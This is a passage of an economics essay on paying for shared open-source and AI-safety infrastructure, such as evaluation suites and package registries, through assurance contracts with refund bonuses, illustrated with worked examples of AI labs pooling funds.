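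In the early years, as with Inspect Evals, even a little help would have been useful, so free riding or inattention explains the lack of help better than fear of waste does. But neglect let faults in the design accumulate, and by January 2026 they were so serious that the Kubernetes committees thought it impossible to continue "even if resources did materialize". InGate was a lumpy good, since a half-finished traffic controller is useless, and it never got far enough to replace the old one. An assurance contract might have suited InGate in 2024. Kubernetes appealed for contributors in general, but its notices do not describe an offer to finish the replacement if, say, ten companies each committed an engineer for a year.

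### Registries and the labs' grants

The organisations that run package registries are trying to avoid the same end. A registry is a public server from which programmers, and increasingly AI agents, download the open-source components their software needs. In September 2025 eight organisations signed Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), a joint letter complaining that a few benefactors were carrying most of the cost while large commercial users paid nothing. In their follow-up of May 2026, the registries expected to serve more than 10 trillion downloads that year, or over a billion an hour, at a cost of millions of dollars. Donations were not growing with the traffic. The registries have set up a working group to find other income, and they now want commercial users as "paying customers".

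Some of these users should be easy to find. On Maven Central, the main registry for Java, 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of usage, according to Sonatype's *From Abuse to Alignment*. But a registry is not really a public good, because it can slow down or charge heavy users and each download adds to its costs. The letter proposes free access for individuals and paid tiers for high-volume users, which seems a better fit than a contract that collects voluntary pledges. The same may be true of alignment services that run on servers, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric.

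AI companies have also become patrons of open-source security. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find and fix flaws, and $4 million in cash for open-source organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. These sums are large for the field, but they may be covering a cost the industry helped create. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* quotes a warning that "grant funding alone" will not solve the problems AI tools cause for security teams.

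The Apache Software Foundation used $1.5 million of the Glasswing money, and $250,000 from another fund, to start a programme on responsible AI with a goal of $10 million over at least three years. It began work with less than a fifth of that. If it had made the $10 million a threshold, it would have had to return the money or wait. A threshold can therefore harm work that can be done a piece at a time.

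### What donations buy

These are only a few vivid cases. Overney, Meinicke and colleagues (2020), in *How to Not Get Rich*, searched almost 78 million projects on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, for links to donation platforms. They found 25,885 projects that asked for money, or about one in 3,000. Among 817 JavaScript projects on two platforms that publish their receipts, the median project received $55 over nine months. The mean was $6,108 because a handful did very well, and 5% received more than $1,000 a month, which is far below a programmer's salary.

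Overney and colleagues also compared activity in 337 projects during the nine months before and after their first donation, and found no strong evidence that donations increased it. Only 16 of the projects received more than $1,000 in those nine months, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from larger sums. Of 540 projects that published their accounts, 64% had spent less than a quarter of what they raised. Some were perhaps saving until they could afford something worthwhile, and some developers may have felt uncomfortable about paying themselves. If the first explanation is right, small gifts are being wasted because no threshold ensures that they add up to a useful amount. A contract that collected nothing until pledges covered a year's salary would at least leave the money with the donors in the meantime.

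GitHub opened a donation scheme, GitHub Sponsors, in 2019. By 2026 it had passed $100 million in total and supported more than 70,000 people and organisations, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*, an average of about $1,400 each since it opened. It has grown quickly, with the latest $10 million arriving in five months. Organisations supplied nearly 40% of the money in 2022, and their average sponsorship was worth almost 15 times an individual's. In the sample used in *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (Hiltz and Ghaleb, 2026), 40,549 accounts gave money and only 7,343 received it. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) reported the most discouraging figure for upkeep, that 76.3% of sponsors had sponsored only once, although a single sponsorship can be a monthly payment that runs for years.

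Two studies examined whether sponsorship changes what developers do. Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, followed about 100,000 GitHub users and found that those who signed up to receive sponsorship increased their output by more than half. Once they were paid, they started fewer new projects and did less community work, but wrote code as often as before. Medappa, Tunc and Li, in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, found that sponsored developers did more maintenance, such as reviewing other people's changes, and about as much new work. They also answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. The studies disagree about new work, and neither is a randomised experiment, but both suggest that payment does not deter developers from the dull tasks that go undone when nobody is paying.

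Companies give far more in labour than in cash. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) reports on a survey in which firms contributed $1.7 billion a year to open source, 86% of it in staff and contractor time. The survey had a breakdown for $162 million of the cash, of which only 4% went directly to maintainers. The widely quoted estimate of $7.7 billion for all organisations was extrapolated from 159 respondents, according to the Open Source Funding Survey. The survey was sent to the mailing lists of GitHub and the Linux Foundation, whose readers are probably keener on open source than most.

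A contract that accepts only money would therefore leave out staff time, the larger of the two budgets. A company might find it easier to promise an engineer for six months, on condition that four other companies do the same, than to get a cheque approved. MLCommons staffs AILuminate in roughly this way, but without making each company's contribution conditional on the others'.

A later survey from the Linux Foundation (2026) reports that companies earn back up to five times what they put into open source. If that were generally true, each company would gain by contributing even if no others did, so there would hardly be a free-rider problem. However, the Linux Foundation depends on such contributions, and the companies that chose to contribute may be those with the most to gain.

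### Where patronage has worked

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is the best counter-example. HP, IBM, Intel, Google and many others fund its foundation, which has long paid Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator. More importantly, these companies' employees write kernel code during working hours. A chipmaker needs Linux to run on its chips, so it pays for that part, and everyone else gets the result. OpenSSL's customers had the same motive when they paid for features, but so many companies need so much from the kernel that some of their engineers end up maintaining the shared parts too.

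Supporters of Blender, a free program for making 3D graphics, paid to release its code in a 2002 campaign. Blender now has a Development Fund, which has employed developers for years using recurring memberships from artists and companies. Epic Games committed $1.2 million over three years in 2019. But artists use Blender every day and know what it is worth to them, while most people who depended on xz-utils had never heard of it. Evaluation suites are in between, because the labs and institutes that run them know what they are using, but the public that benefits from the results does not.

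Germany uses taxes to pay for the maintenance of open-source software. Its Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, contracts with projects for specified maintenance work. The contracts start at €50,000 and last 6 to 24 months. Outsourcing Today's *The impact of public funding on open source software development* puts the annual budget at around €19 million. Domenech Burin, who works for the agency, compared 12 repositories that it had funded, from four projects, with 62 similar ones that it had not, to estimate what would have happened in each funded repository without the money.

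Commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by an estimated 144%, and accepted proposals for changes by 176%. The uncertainty is wide, and Domenech Burin treats the figures as evidence of an increase rather than a measure of its size. There was no significant effect on how many people contributed, how many problems they resolved or how often they released new versions. The agency seems to have bought more work from the same people. That work is worth having, but a project that relied on a single tired maintainer may still do so after the contract.

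Most of this evidence suffers from selection bias. People study OpenSSL and xz-utils because they went wrong, while nobody writes about the thousands of small libraries that volunteers have maintained for decades without trouble. Successes mislead in the same way, since the kernel and Blender are famous partly because they survived. Well-funded software also fails. In 2020 attackers hid a back door in updates from SolarWinds, a company with paying customers and a large staff, and OpenSSL has continued to have flaws since it could afford eight people. A fair test would compare the rate of serious flaws in funded and unfunded projects of similar size and importance. Domenech Burin's study comes closest, but it measures activity rather than security.

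The disasters show that patronage can fail for software that thousands of rich companies depend on, and that the users may not notice until repair is expensive or impossible. They do not prove that patronage usually fails.

### A single pledge and a recurring cost

Nearly all of these failures happened after the software had been built and widely adopted. A standard assurance contract raises money once, which would have paid for writing OpenSSL but not for anyone to keep reviewing it in 2014. Donors could instead fund an endowment and use the returns to pay for maintenance. If it paid out 4% a year, covering the full upkeep of Inspect Evals at £360,000 a year would require £9 million. That is enough to pay for 25 years of maintenance directly, but the library's tests may be obsolete in five.

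The obvious alternative is to renew the pledges, with a new threshold each time. Renewal is harder than the first round, however, because the tool already exists. Suppose a working evaluation suite is worth 100 a year to a company and the company's share of the cost is 30. If the launch depends on its pledge, the company would lose 100 by refusing and save 30, so it pledges. A year later the suite is running, and without upkeep it would still be worth 80 in the coming year, 40 in the year after and nothing in the third. Refusing now would lose the company 20 and save it 30. A board that looks only one year ahead, or expects to be able to rejoin later, will refuse even though its refusal stops the work.

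If the pledge instead covers three years, the company would save 90 by refusing but lose 20, then 60, then 100, a total of 180, so it should pledge. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for any tool that decays slowly at first and quickly later, as Ingress NGINX appears to have done. The example supports Zemlin's decision to ask for three years at a time. It also assumes that the company is pivotal, which depends on how the threshold is set, both at launch and at renewal.

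The Core Infrastructure Initiative shows that companies will commit to three years of funding, at least after a scare. The weakness of a fixed term is that it ends, and OpenSSL could not hire on the sponsorship it had afterwards. A renewable contract could have sponsors decide on the next term a year before the money runs out. If the pledges fell short, staff would have time to look for other income or other jobs, and users could plan a migration while the software was still safe to run. For upkeep, a threshold helps most with hiring. Six sponsors who may each leave at any time cannot support a salary, but they could if each committed for three years on condition that the others did too.

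An assurance contract can work only if the maintainers are prepared to stop when pledges fall short. The Ingress NGINX maintainers generously kept working at weekends for years, so users did not have to choose between paying and losing the tool until it was too late to pay. A conscientious maintainer may be unable to threaten to stop security fixes for such widely used software. The threat would be easier to make for an evaluation library, because a few months without upkeep would not leave anyone's servers open to attack.

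## A contract among a few funders who know what the good is worth

A lab deciding whether to help pay for a shared tool has to guess what will happen if it refuses. That guess is easiest to analyse when there are few possible funders and each knows what the tool is worth to the others. In an invented example, six AI labs each value an open evaluation suite at $3 million, and building the suite and maintaining it for several years would cost $12 million. No lab will buy it alone, because it would lose $9 million. But the suite is worth $18 million to the six labs together, so they would gain $6 million in total by sharing the cost.

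### Tabarrok's contract

Tabarrok defines a dominant assurance contract by three terms, (F, S, K). If at least K labs pledge, each pledger pays S and the organiser builds the suite. If fewer pledge, they pay nothing and the organiser gives each of them a refund bonus of F. A lab that doesn't pledge pays nothing and gets no bonus, but it can use the suite if the others fund it.

Say the organiser sets K at 6, S at $2 million and F at $50,000. The table shows what one lab gains in each case under this contract and under one that needs only five pledgers at $2.4 million each. Either contract covers the $12 million cost.

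| Contract | Other labs that pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 6, S = $2 million | All five | $1 million | 0 |
| K = 6, S = $2 million | Four or fewer | $50,000 | 0 |
| K = 5, S = $2.4 million | All five | $600,000 | $3 million |
| K = 5, S = $2.4 million | Exactly four | $600,000 | 0 |
| K = 5, S = $2.4 million | Three or fewer | $50,000 | 0 |

When all six must join, pledging is better in both rows, so it is the dominant strategy. The bonus F can be small, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing. If a legal review costs a lab $30,000, a bonus of $50,000 leaves it $20,000 ahead when the contract fails.

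A for-profit organiser would charge more. With K at 6, it could set S just below $3 million, keep almost the whole $6 million gain, and still get six signatures. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down to the cost divided by the number of pledgers, here $2 million, though the labs would have to coordinate a little to choose the cheapest organiser. A nonprofit that publishes its budget might reach that price more directly.

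With K at 5, a lab that expects the other five to pledge gains $3 million by staying out and only $600,000 by joining. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* describes contributing with a refund bonus as "always a good move", but that is untrue here. The bonus still rules out the outcome in which nobody pledges. Six equilibria remain, one for each lab that might stay out. The organiser builds the suite in all of them, but every lab would like to be the one that stays out.

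If they cannot settle who it will be, the contract may fail. Suppose each lab pledges with the same probability p, and p is such that pledging and refusing are equally good on average. Without a bonus, pledging yields $600,000 if at least four of the other five pledge, and refusing yields $3 million if all five do. In millions of dollars, the two are equal when

0.6 × [5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵] = 3p⁵,

which gives p = 5/9, or about 56%. At least five labs then pledge only 17% of the time. A bonus of $50,000 raises this to 24%, and a bonus of $500,000 raises it to 45%. With the larger bonus, the organiser would have to expect to pay out about $950,000 per attempt on average, so the promise is no longer free.

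Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes the same problem among owners of assets that are worth more combined, where owners who refuse to sell can earn more than those who agree. There too, the bonus removes the equilibria in which the deal always fails and makes a deal more likely when everyone is randomising, but owners are still tempted to hold out.

If only pledgers could use the suite, a lab would gain nothing by refusing, and Tabarrok shows that pledging would then be dominant whatever K was. But the suite would no longer be open to outside researchers, and exclusion may still not be enough to make every lab pledge. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which some parties gain by staying out while others build an excludable good, then negotiating for access. A lab might reasonably expect to buy a licence to the finished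 suite for less than $2.4 million.

### A bonus in proportion to the pledge

Real labs differ in how much they would use a suite. Suppose two value it at $5 million, two at $3 million and two at $1 million. The total is still $18 million, but the two labs that value it least would refuse to pay $2 million each, so a contract that needs all six would fail. An organiser who knew every lab's value could write a different price into each lab's contract. Otherwise, the organiser can let the labs choose their own pledges.

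Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, proposed a contract that does this. The threshold is a sum of money, and each lab pledges whatever it likes. If the pledges fall short, the organiser refunds them and divides a fixed bonus pool among the labs in proportion to their pledges.

Let h be the threshold, B the bonus pool, x one lab's pledge and v the suite's value to that lab. Total pledges cannot settle below h, because a lab could raise its pledge slightly, stay below the threshold and collect a larger share of the pool. A lone pledger would already have the whole pool, but then other labs would pledge to get a share. Total pledges cannot settle above h either, because any pledger could cut its pledge slightly and still get the suite. The equilibrium total is therefore exactly h, and every pledger is pivotal.

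Consider a pledger who cuts its pledge by one dollar at that point. The contract fails, so it loses its net gain of v − x and collects a bonus of almost xB/h. Cutting further would only shrink its share of the pool. It will therefore leave its pledge alone if

v − x ≥ xB/h, which rearranges to x ≤ v × h/(h + B).

The limits on individual pledges must add up to at least h, or the labs cannot reach the threshold. Adding them up shows that B must not exceed the suite's total value minus h. If B meets this condition, Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, conclude that in equilibrium the contract always succeeds and nobody collects a bonus. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari (2016), in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects*, use the same steps for a version that also rewards people for bringing in other pledgers.

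In the original example, with six equal labs, the largest permissible pool is $18 million minus $12 million, or $6 million. Each lab then pledges at most 12/18 of $3 million, which is $2 million. Six such pledges only just reach $12 million, so every lab must pay exactly $2 million. A smaller pool leaves room for unequal shares:

| Bonus pool | Most a lab could pay | Least a lab could pay |
|---|---|---|
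| $1 million | $2.77 million | 0 |
| $3 million | $2.40 million | 0 |
| $4.5 million | $2.18 million | $1.09 million |
| $6 million | $2 million | $2 million |

With a pool of $3 million, five labs could end up paying $2.4 million each and the sixth nothing, as in the contract with K at 5. So even a small pool rules out equilibria in which the contract fails, but the labs still have to agree on who pays what, and disagreement can cause a project to fail. In *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods*, Alberti and Cartwright (2016) argue that experimental groups have a poor record of providing such goods because they struggle to agree on how to divide the cost.

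The $6 million pool also divides the cost sensibly when the labs value the suite differently. Each lab pays two-thirds of what the suite is worth to it, so the two largest users pay $3.33 million each, the middle two pay $2 million each and the smallest two pay about $670,000 each. Economists call these Lindahl prices because each lab's share of the cost matches its share of the benefit. Zubrickas, in *The provision point mechanism with reward money*, found that a pool of a particular size makes this proportional outcome the only equilibrium. The organiser needs to know only the total value to set the pool, and each lab can work out its pledge from its own value and the published figures. Pledging this amount is not a dominant strategy, however, since a lab that expected the others to pledge more would want to pledge less.

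This precision leaves no margin for error. With a $6 million pool, the labs would be just as well off if they all pledged slightly too little and split the pool, because each would receive about $1 million in cash, matching its $1 million net gain from the suite. If one lab valued the suite at only $2.9 million, the total value would be $17.9 million, the pool would be too large, and no set of pledges would be stable. A cautious organiser would choose a smaller pool. A $4.5 million pool would work as long as the total value was at least $16.5 million, and it would still make every lab pay more than $1 million.

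When pledges are visible, everyone can also wait to see what the others do, then rush to pledge at the deadline, because a late pledge earns as large a bonus as an early one under Zubrickas's rule. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem and recommends a bonus that shrinks with delay. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) studies a simpler version that pays bonuses only on pledges made in the first half of the campaign. With six labs, the organiser could also ask for sealed pledges on a single day.

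### Would the organiser really give up?

The contract with K at 6 depends on a threat to abandon the suite if even one lab refuses. If five sign and the sixth does not, the organiser pays $250,000 in bonuses and the contract ends. But the suite is still worth $15 million to the five willing labs and costs $12 million. An organiser who wants it to exist will offer those five a new contract at $2.4 million each, and they will accept, because each gains $600,000. The sixth lab then gets a suite worth $3 million to it for free. If it can foresee this, it will refuse the original offer, and so might any of the others.

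Dixit and Olson's *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997) raised a general version of this objection. The Coase theorem holds that people who can make and enforce agreements without cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson replied that people first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. In their public-goods model, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and very small transaction costs are enough to upset the efficient equilibrium. Paltseva and Ellingsen's *Confining the Coase Theorem* found that two parties still reach an efficient agreement when taking part is voluntary, but that larger groups sometimes cannot.

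The threat does not have to be certain, though. Suppose a lab expects the other five to sign, and believes it has a probability q of getting the suite even if it refuses. Refusing is worth 3q million dollars on average, and signing is worth $1 million, so the lab should sign if q is below one-third. In general, it should sign if q is below 1 − S/v. The threshold rises to one-half if a new contract would take a year to arrange and the lab would lose $1 million of the suite's value in the meantime.

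An organiser can try to lower q by writing into the contract that it will not make another offer for two years, or by committing its engineers to other work if the pledges fall short. Tabarrok assumes that courts would make an organiser pay the bonuses, just as a lottery has to pay its prizes, and courts could presumably also enforce a promise not to make another offer. But that promise would not bind the five willing labs, which could hire someone else to build the suite. The organiser's threat is therefore most believable when few other teams could do the work.

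Goodwill can also undermine the threat to withhold the good if a contract fails. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, a 2023 essay, describes a contract that asked users of the forecasting site Manifold for $2,500 in play money to pay for a dark mode. The contract failed, but the site got its dark mode anyway. Anyone who had refused to pledge lost nothing and would have less reason to take the next such contract seriously. Tabarrok's 1998 paper left open how the prospect of a second offer would change people's response to the first.

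The organiser could set K at 5 from the start, so that a merger or legal concerns at one lab could not block the suite. If each lab independently has a 10% chance of dropping out, all six will sign only 53% of the time, while at least five will sign 89% of the time. But the 89% assumes that no lab holds out on purpose, and a threshold of 5 gives each lab a reason to hold out. The organiser would therefore do better with K at 6 if the funders are reliable but selfish, and with K at 5 if they are public-spirited but may be unable to commit.

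### A patron waiting nearby

If the labs believe that a wealthy foundation will cover any shortfall, no lab is pivotal, because each expects to get the suite whether or not it pledges. Refusing is then worth $3 million to a lab, and pledging is worth $1 million. The refund bonus makes no difference, since a contract that the foundation rescues does not fail. If every lab reasons this way, the foundation has to pay the full $12 million or go without the suite.

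The foundation would find it hardest to refuse when the contract had nearly succeeded. With five labs signed up, a gift of $2 million would release $10 million from the labs, so each dollar it gave would buy six dollars' worth of the evaluation suite. Almost any grantmaker that cared about AI safety would be tempted, and the sixth lab would know that. The 2023 essay describes a contract for a book review that stopped at nine of the ten pledges it needed, $25 short. Its author thought that "a kind soul" would have paid the rest on a site that showed the running total. In a small group of labs, the prospect of such a rescue would be a reason to keep the total secret.

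A foundation that wants the labs to pay can make its money part of the contract, for example by promising $6 million only if all six labs pledge $1 million each. Signing would then be worth $2 million to a lab, so it should sign unless it thinks the chance of getting the suite anyway is above two-thirds. The threshold would otherwise be one-third. The foundation would still have to withhold its money if only five labs signed. Labs would be more likely to believe it would do so if it had a published rule against topping up failed contracts and another project ready to receive the money.

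This objection matters more if the predicted wave of AI philanthropy arrives. A lab will find it harder to believe that its own $2 million is needed if donors can easily afford the whole suite. The suite would also be less likely to go unfunded, so if the contract failed, the donors might be the only ones worse off.

### When one lab would pay alone

The example assumes that no single lab would pay $12 million. Cason and colleagues likewise assume in their model that nobody values the project at more than its full cost. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson considered the opposite case, in which one member of a group values a public good at more than it costs. That member may buy it alone while the smaller members free-ride.

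Suppose one lab values the suite at $13 million and the other five value it at $1 million each, so the total is still $18 million. The first lab gains $1 million even if it pays for everything, and the others each gain $1 million without paying. Something like this seems to have happened with Petri and Gemma Scope.

A contract could in principle divide the cost more fairly. Under Zubrickas's formula with a $6 million pool, the large lab would pay $8.67 million and each small lab about $670,000. But the formula assumes that there will be no suite if the contract fails. Here the small labs know that the large lab would build it anyway, so they could pledge too little, make the contract fail, collect their bonuses and still get the suite. To get them to pay, the large lab would have to convince them that it wouldn't build the suite if the contract failed, even though it badly wants it.

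Two or three labs can create the same difficulty. If three of them value the suite at $5 million each, they could fund it for $4 million apiece, and no one would believe a threat to cancel because a fourth had refused. An organiser should therefore design the contract for the smallest group that would go ahead without the rest. Other labs might still give something, but the contract could not make the project depend on their contributions.

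### Who puts up the bonus

An organiser needs to have the money for the bonus even if it never expects to pay it, and most maintainers of alignment tools are nonprofits with little to spare. Cason and colleagues acknowledge that funders may be reluctant to risk their own capital on refund bonuses. The 2023 essay suggests that an investor or advertiser could put up the money in return for a cut if the contract succeeds, but for an open evaluation suite a philanthropic sponsor seems more likely.

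How much the sponsor risks depends heavily on the design. With K at 6 and F at $50,000, the sponsor can lose at most $250,000, about 2% of the cost of the suite, because the contract fails only if at least one lab refuses. Zubrickas's contract needs a pool of $6 million, half the cost, to guarantee equal shares, and the sponsor would lose the entire pool even if the labs missed the threshold by a dollar.

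A sponsor can also lose money by overestimating what the suite is worth. Suppose it thinks the suite is worth $3 million to each lab when it is worth only $1.8 million. With K at 6 and S at $2 million, there are equilibria in which five labs pledge, the sixth refuses, and the five collect $50,000 each. None of the five wants the suite at $2 million, and each pledges only because it expects the contract to fail. The bonus thus discourages organisers from offering projects that funders do not want, but an honest organiser who overestimates demand may also have to pay it. This risk is greater when funders' valuations are private.

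Large bonuses can also encourage collusion. In the $3 million example, six labs would have no reason to make Tabarrok's contract fail deliberately, because they would collect at most $250,000 between them and give up a joint gain of $6 million. With a $6 million bonus pool, they would be almost indifferent between funding the project and making the contract fail. Economists call an outcome a strong Nash equilibrium if no group can make all its members better off by changing their choices together. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) applies this stricter test to agreements that players sign before a game begins, and gives conditions under which cooperation passes it and signing is a dominant strategy for everyone.

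For a small group of labs with similar needs, a small fixed bonus and a requirement that all of them join therefore look better than a large proportional pool. A large bonus may also lead the labs to expect a rescue, because they can see that a sponsor able to risk $6 million could afford to fill a $2 million gap if they don't pay.

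## A contract among many funders with private values

Six labs can learn a good deal about one another's needs, but when an organiser appeals to thousands of researchers, engineers and small donors, neither the organiser nor the other people can find out what an evaluation suite is worth to each person. Tabarrok took up this case in the later part of his 1998 paper. He assumes that each person knows her own private value, that the values are drawn independently at random, and that everyone knows the probabilities. As before, each pledger pays S if at least K people pledge and receives a bonus of F otherwise.

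### Who pledges

Pledging is no longer a dominant strategy, because a person with little interest in the suite would lose by paying S for it. Compared with refusing, a pledge has three effects. She pays S if the contract succeeds and collects F if it fails, and if exactly K − 1 others have pledged, she gets a suite that would otherwise not exist. Only this last effect depends on how much she values the suite. So there is a cut-off, V*, and people pledge if their value is above it. Someone exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way:

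V* × P(exactly K − 1 others pledge) + F × P(fewer than K − 1 others pledge) = S × P(at least K − 1 others pledge).

Raising the price raises the cut-off, and raising the bonus lowers it.

Tabarrok then works out what the organiser can expect to collect from N people after paying any bonuses. The price and the bonus drop out of the answer, which is

V* × K × P(exactly K of the N people pledge).

All the revenue comes from the chance that the pledges exactly meet the threshold. In that case, each pledge decides whether the suite is funded, so each pledger will pay for it as she would for a private purchase. If the pledges fall short of the threshold or exceed it, her own pledge doesn't affect whether she gets the suite, so she has no selfish reason to pay for it.

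Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to make. For an odd number of people, the organiser earns most by setting K at (N + 1)/2 and choosing a price and bonus that put the cut-off at one-half. Each person then has an even chance of pledging, and the contract, which needs a majority to pledge, succeeds half the time. Every failure is a waste, because everyone wants the good and it is free to produce. The organiser could make failure rarer by lowering K, but pledgers would then be pivotal less often and would pay less.

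### Why a larger crowd helps so little

Tabarrok mistakenly wrote that expected profit in this example is proportional to N/2. K grows in proportion to N, but the chance of landing exactly on the threshold shrinks as the crowd grows, just as a thousand coin tosses are less likely than ten to come out exactly even. That chance is about 0.8/√N. Multiplying it by V* × K, which is N/4, gives expected revenue of about 0.2√N.

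| People | Total value of the good | Chance of landing exactly on the threshold | Contract's expected revenue | Revenue from selling access at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 29% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 8% | 2 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.8% | 20 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.08% | 200 | 250,000 |

With 100 people the contract raises, on average, 4% of what the good is worth to them, and with 10,000 it raises 0.4%. The organiser pays for the good only when the contract succeeds, which is half the time, so 10,000 people who together value the good at 5,000 could support a cost of about 40.

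The last column shows what an organiser could earn by charging 0.5 for access and excluding everyone who did not pay. Revenue then grows in proportion to the number of potential users, which helps to explain why OpenSSL's support contracts have paid for more developers than its donations did. But half the researchers who want an alignment tool would go without it, so the tool would no longer be open infrastructure.

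### What the bonus adds

Since S and F drop out of the revenue formula, an organiser can reach the same cut-off with a large bonus, a small one or none. The table uses 101 people and a threshold of 51.

| Price | Refund bonus | Collected on average | Paid in bonuses on average | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.074 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.082 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 2.0 |

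A plain assurance contract therefore earns as much as one with a bonus. In the bottom row, the organiser is close to betting on a coin toss, gaining about 27 if the contract succeeds and losing about 23 if it fails.

The bonus still rules out the equilibrium in which nobody pledges, as it did with the six labs. But a bonus of 0.01 would be enough for that if pledging takes almost no effort, so ruling out this equilibrium doesn't justify a large bonus.

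Having an outside sponsor put up the money doesn't help much either. In the bottom row, the good costs 27. The pledgers pay for it when the contract succeeds, and the sponsor pays about 23 when it fails, or 11.6 on average across both outcomes. If the sponsor instead tossed a coin and bought the good outright on heads, it would spend about 13.6 on average. The contract therefore saves the sponsor 2, which is the revenue that the pledgers' chance of being pivotal would have yielded anyway.

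### Could a cleverer contract do better?

Tabarrok's contract charges everyone the same price, but varying the price would not solve the problem in general. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that no design can. In their setting, a group must decide yes or no unanimously, and each person's value is private and independent of the others'. As the group grows, the probability that it says yes when it should falls to zero. They give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that yes is the efficient answer.

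*Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) sets out several more conditions that the theorem needs when applied to public goods. People report their values honestly only if it is in their interest, nobody has to take part at a loss, the payments must cover the cost, and the cost grows in proportion to the size of the group. The theorem does not apply when a government taxes people who would rather not pay.

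The condition on cost matters here because an evaluation suite costs about as much to write for 10,000 users as for 100, whereas a bigger town needs a longer dike. Xi and Xie cite Martin Hellwig's 2003 result that the difficulty fades in a large group if the cost stays fixed, and they find the dividing line between his result and the earlier theorem. The most that anyone can collect grows with √N. If the cost grows faster than that, the probability of getting the good falls to zero, and if it grows more slowly, a suitable scheme can bring the probability close to one.

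Xi and Xie's own scheme asks everybody to report a value, and the organiser builds the good unless the total falls too far below the expected total. Each person pays the lowest value she could have reported without stopping the project, which for many people is nothing. If the organiser allows a large shortfall, the good nearly always gets built but hardly anyone pays, while a stricter limit raises more money but stops more projects. The organiser needs to know only the average value, whereas Tabarrok's organiser has to know the whole distribution of values.

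If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Xi and Xie's budget formula implies that no voluntary scheme can raise more than about 0.23√N on average. Tabarrok's simple contract raises 0.2√N, which is close to that limit.

A fixed cost therefore helps software in principle, but the number of users has to be enormous. Suppose each user of Inspect Evals would value proper upkeep at between nothing and £1,000 a year. Upkeep costs about £360,000, so it would be worth paying for if there were 720 users. To cover that cost even half the time, Tabarrok's contract would need about 800,000 users, which is far more than the number of people who do AI safety research.

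### When pledgers know more about one another

These results assume that values are independent, which is doubtful for safety tools. If a widely used model caused a serious accident, red-team data would become more valuable to nearly everyone. Xi and Xie note that in 2008 Kosenok and Severinov found efficient schemes for correlated values, but those schemes require the organiser to know exactly how the values vary together, which nobody knows for AI researchers.

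Zubrickas's contract with proportional bonuses appears to avoid the square-root limit because it always succeeds in equilibrium. But as *Analyzing Crowdfunding of Public Projects Under Dynamic Beliefs* (Damle and Gujar, 2024) states, this literature assumes that everyone knows the project's total value and knows that it exceeds the target. A close estimate of the total doesn't remove the limit. With 10,000 independent values between 0 and 1, the total is almost certain to be within 2% of 5,000, but the limit is still about 23. Every pledger can be pivotal only if they can all work out exactly what the total will be.

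It helps much more if the organiser can find people who all value the good at some minimum amount. If 100 people have values between 1 and 2, a contract that requires all of them to pledge 0.99 makes pledging a dominant strategy again, and it raises 99 of a total value of about 150. But the contract fails if even one person does not care about the good. If each of the 100 has a 1% chance of not caring, it fails 63% of the time.

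Tabarrok has an example between these extremes, in which the values of 100 people cluster around one-half. The best terms require all 100 to pledge, with a cut-off of 0.243. He puts the chance of success at over 99%, but his other figures fit only a standard deviation of 1/12, which makes the chance about 90%. Expected revenue is still about 22 out of a total value of 50, compared with 2 when values are spread evenly. Evaluation organisations that all run the same kinds of test might have values this similar, but a crowd of researchers would include many people who would never use the tool.

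The ceiling applies to a series of offers as well as a single one, so if people expect a second offer after a failed contract, the two rounds together cannot raise more than about 2.3 on average. Suppose that 50 people pledge when the threshold is 51 and the cut-off is one-half. The organiser now has the names of 50 people who value the good at 0.5 or more, and could offer them a new contract that needs all 50 and raises nearly 25. This could work once, on people who did not expect it. If they had expected it, some of the 50 would not have pledged in the first round, to avoid being asked for more in the second.

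### Goods without a sharp threshold

So far we have assumed, as Tabarrok does, that the good is worth nothing until funding reaches the threshold and is worth its full value from then on. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, object that his result depends on this assumption. They argue that if value instead rises smoothly with funding, however steeply, his contract can leave the good underfunded to any degree.

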